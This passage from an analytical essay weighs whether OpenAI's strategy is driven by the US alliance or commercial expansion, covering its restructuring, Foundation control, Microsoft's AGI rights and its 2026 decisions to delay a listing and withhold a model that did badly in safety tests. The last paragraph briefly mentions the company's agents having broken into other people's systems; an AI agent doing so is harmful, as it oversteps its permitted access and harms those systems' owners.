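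Evidence for this reading includes the surveillance clauses that protect only US persons, the UAE's promise to match investment in the United States, and OpenAI's preference for "American rather than PRC technology". But an organisation that cared only about the alliance probably would not have proposed a global body with Chinese members while Trump was travelling to Beijing. It would also have had good reason to build in Britain, one of America's closest allies, but OpenAI paused its project there over costs.

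**The strategy is mainly commercial expansion presented in terms of values.** The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* describes the April statement as a justification for OpenAI's business decisions. *OpenAI Report Card* goes further and argues that "it was never realistic" to expect the company to put its nonprofit mission ahead of profits. The pause in Britain fits this reading better than the other two, as does OpenAI's description of most of the world as a "total addressable market". Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI announced its plan for a stock-market listing while Altman published a post against letting a few companies or governments control AI.

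The company's finances also reward growth in ways the Charter's drafters could not have foreseen. The Foundation will receive additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion, based on its 2025 valuation. Not For Private Gain warns that this could lead even the charity to favour speed over caution. It also notes that the restructuring gave Microsoft rights to AGI. The older terms had excluded AGI so that OpenAI could choose not to sell it.

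The Foundation still appoints every director, so the Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* (2026) overstates the investors' power when it treats the Foundation's 26% stake as the loss of nearly three-quarters of its control. Shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months, but only with a two-thirds vote. If each share carries one vote, removing a director without the Foundation's support when the restructuring closed would have required about 90% of the shares the Foundation didn't own.

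OpenAI's conduct in September 2026 is the best evidence against the commercial reading. It postponed its listing, held back a model that had done badly in safety tests and supported a slowdown, while still far from making a profit. These decisions also had commercial advantages. A company whose agents have broken into other people's systems may lose customers if it releases a less reliable model, and a coordinated slowdown puts it at less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone because its rivals have to wait too. Continuing to wait after a competitor had released a better model would be much harder to explain as good business.
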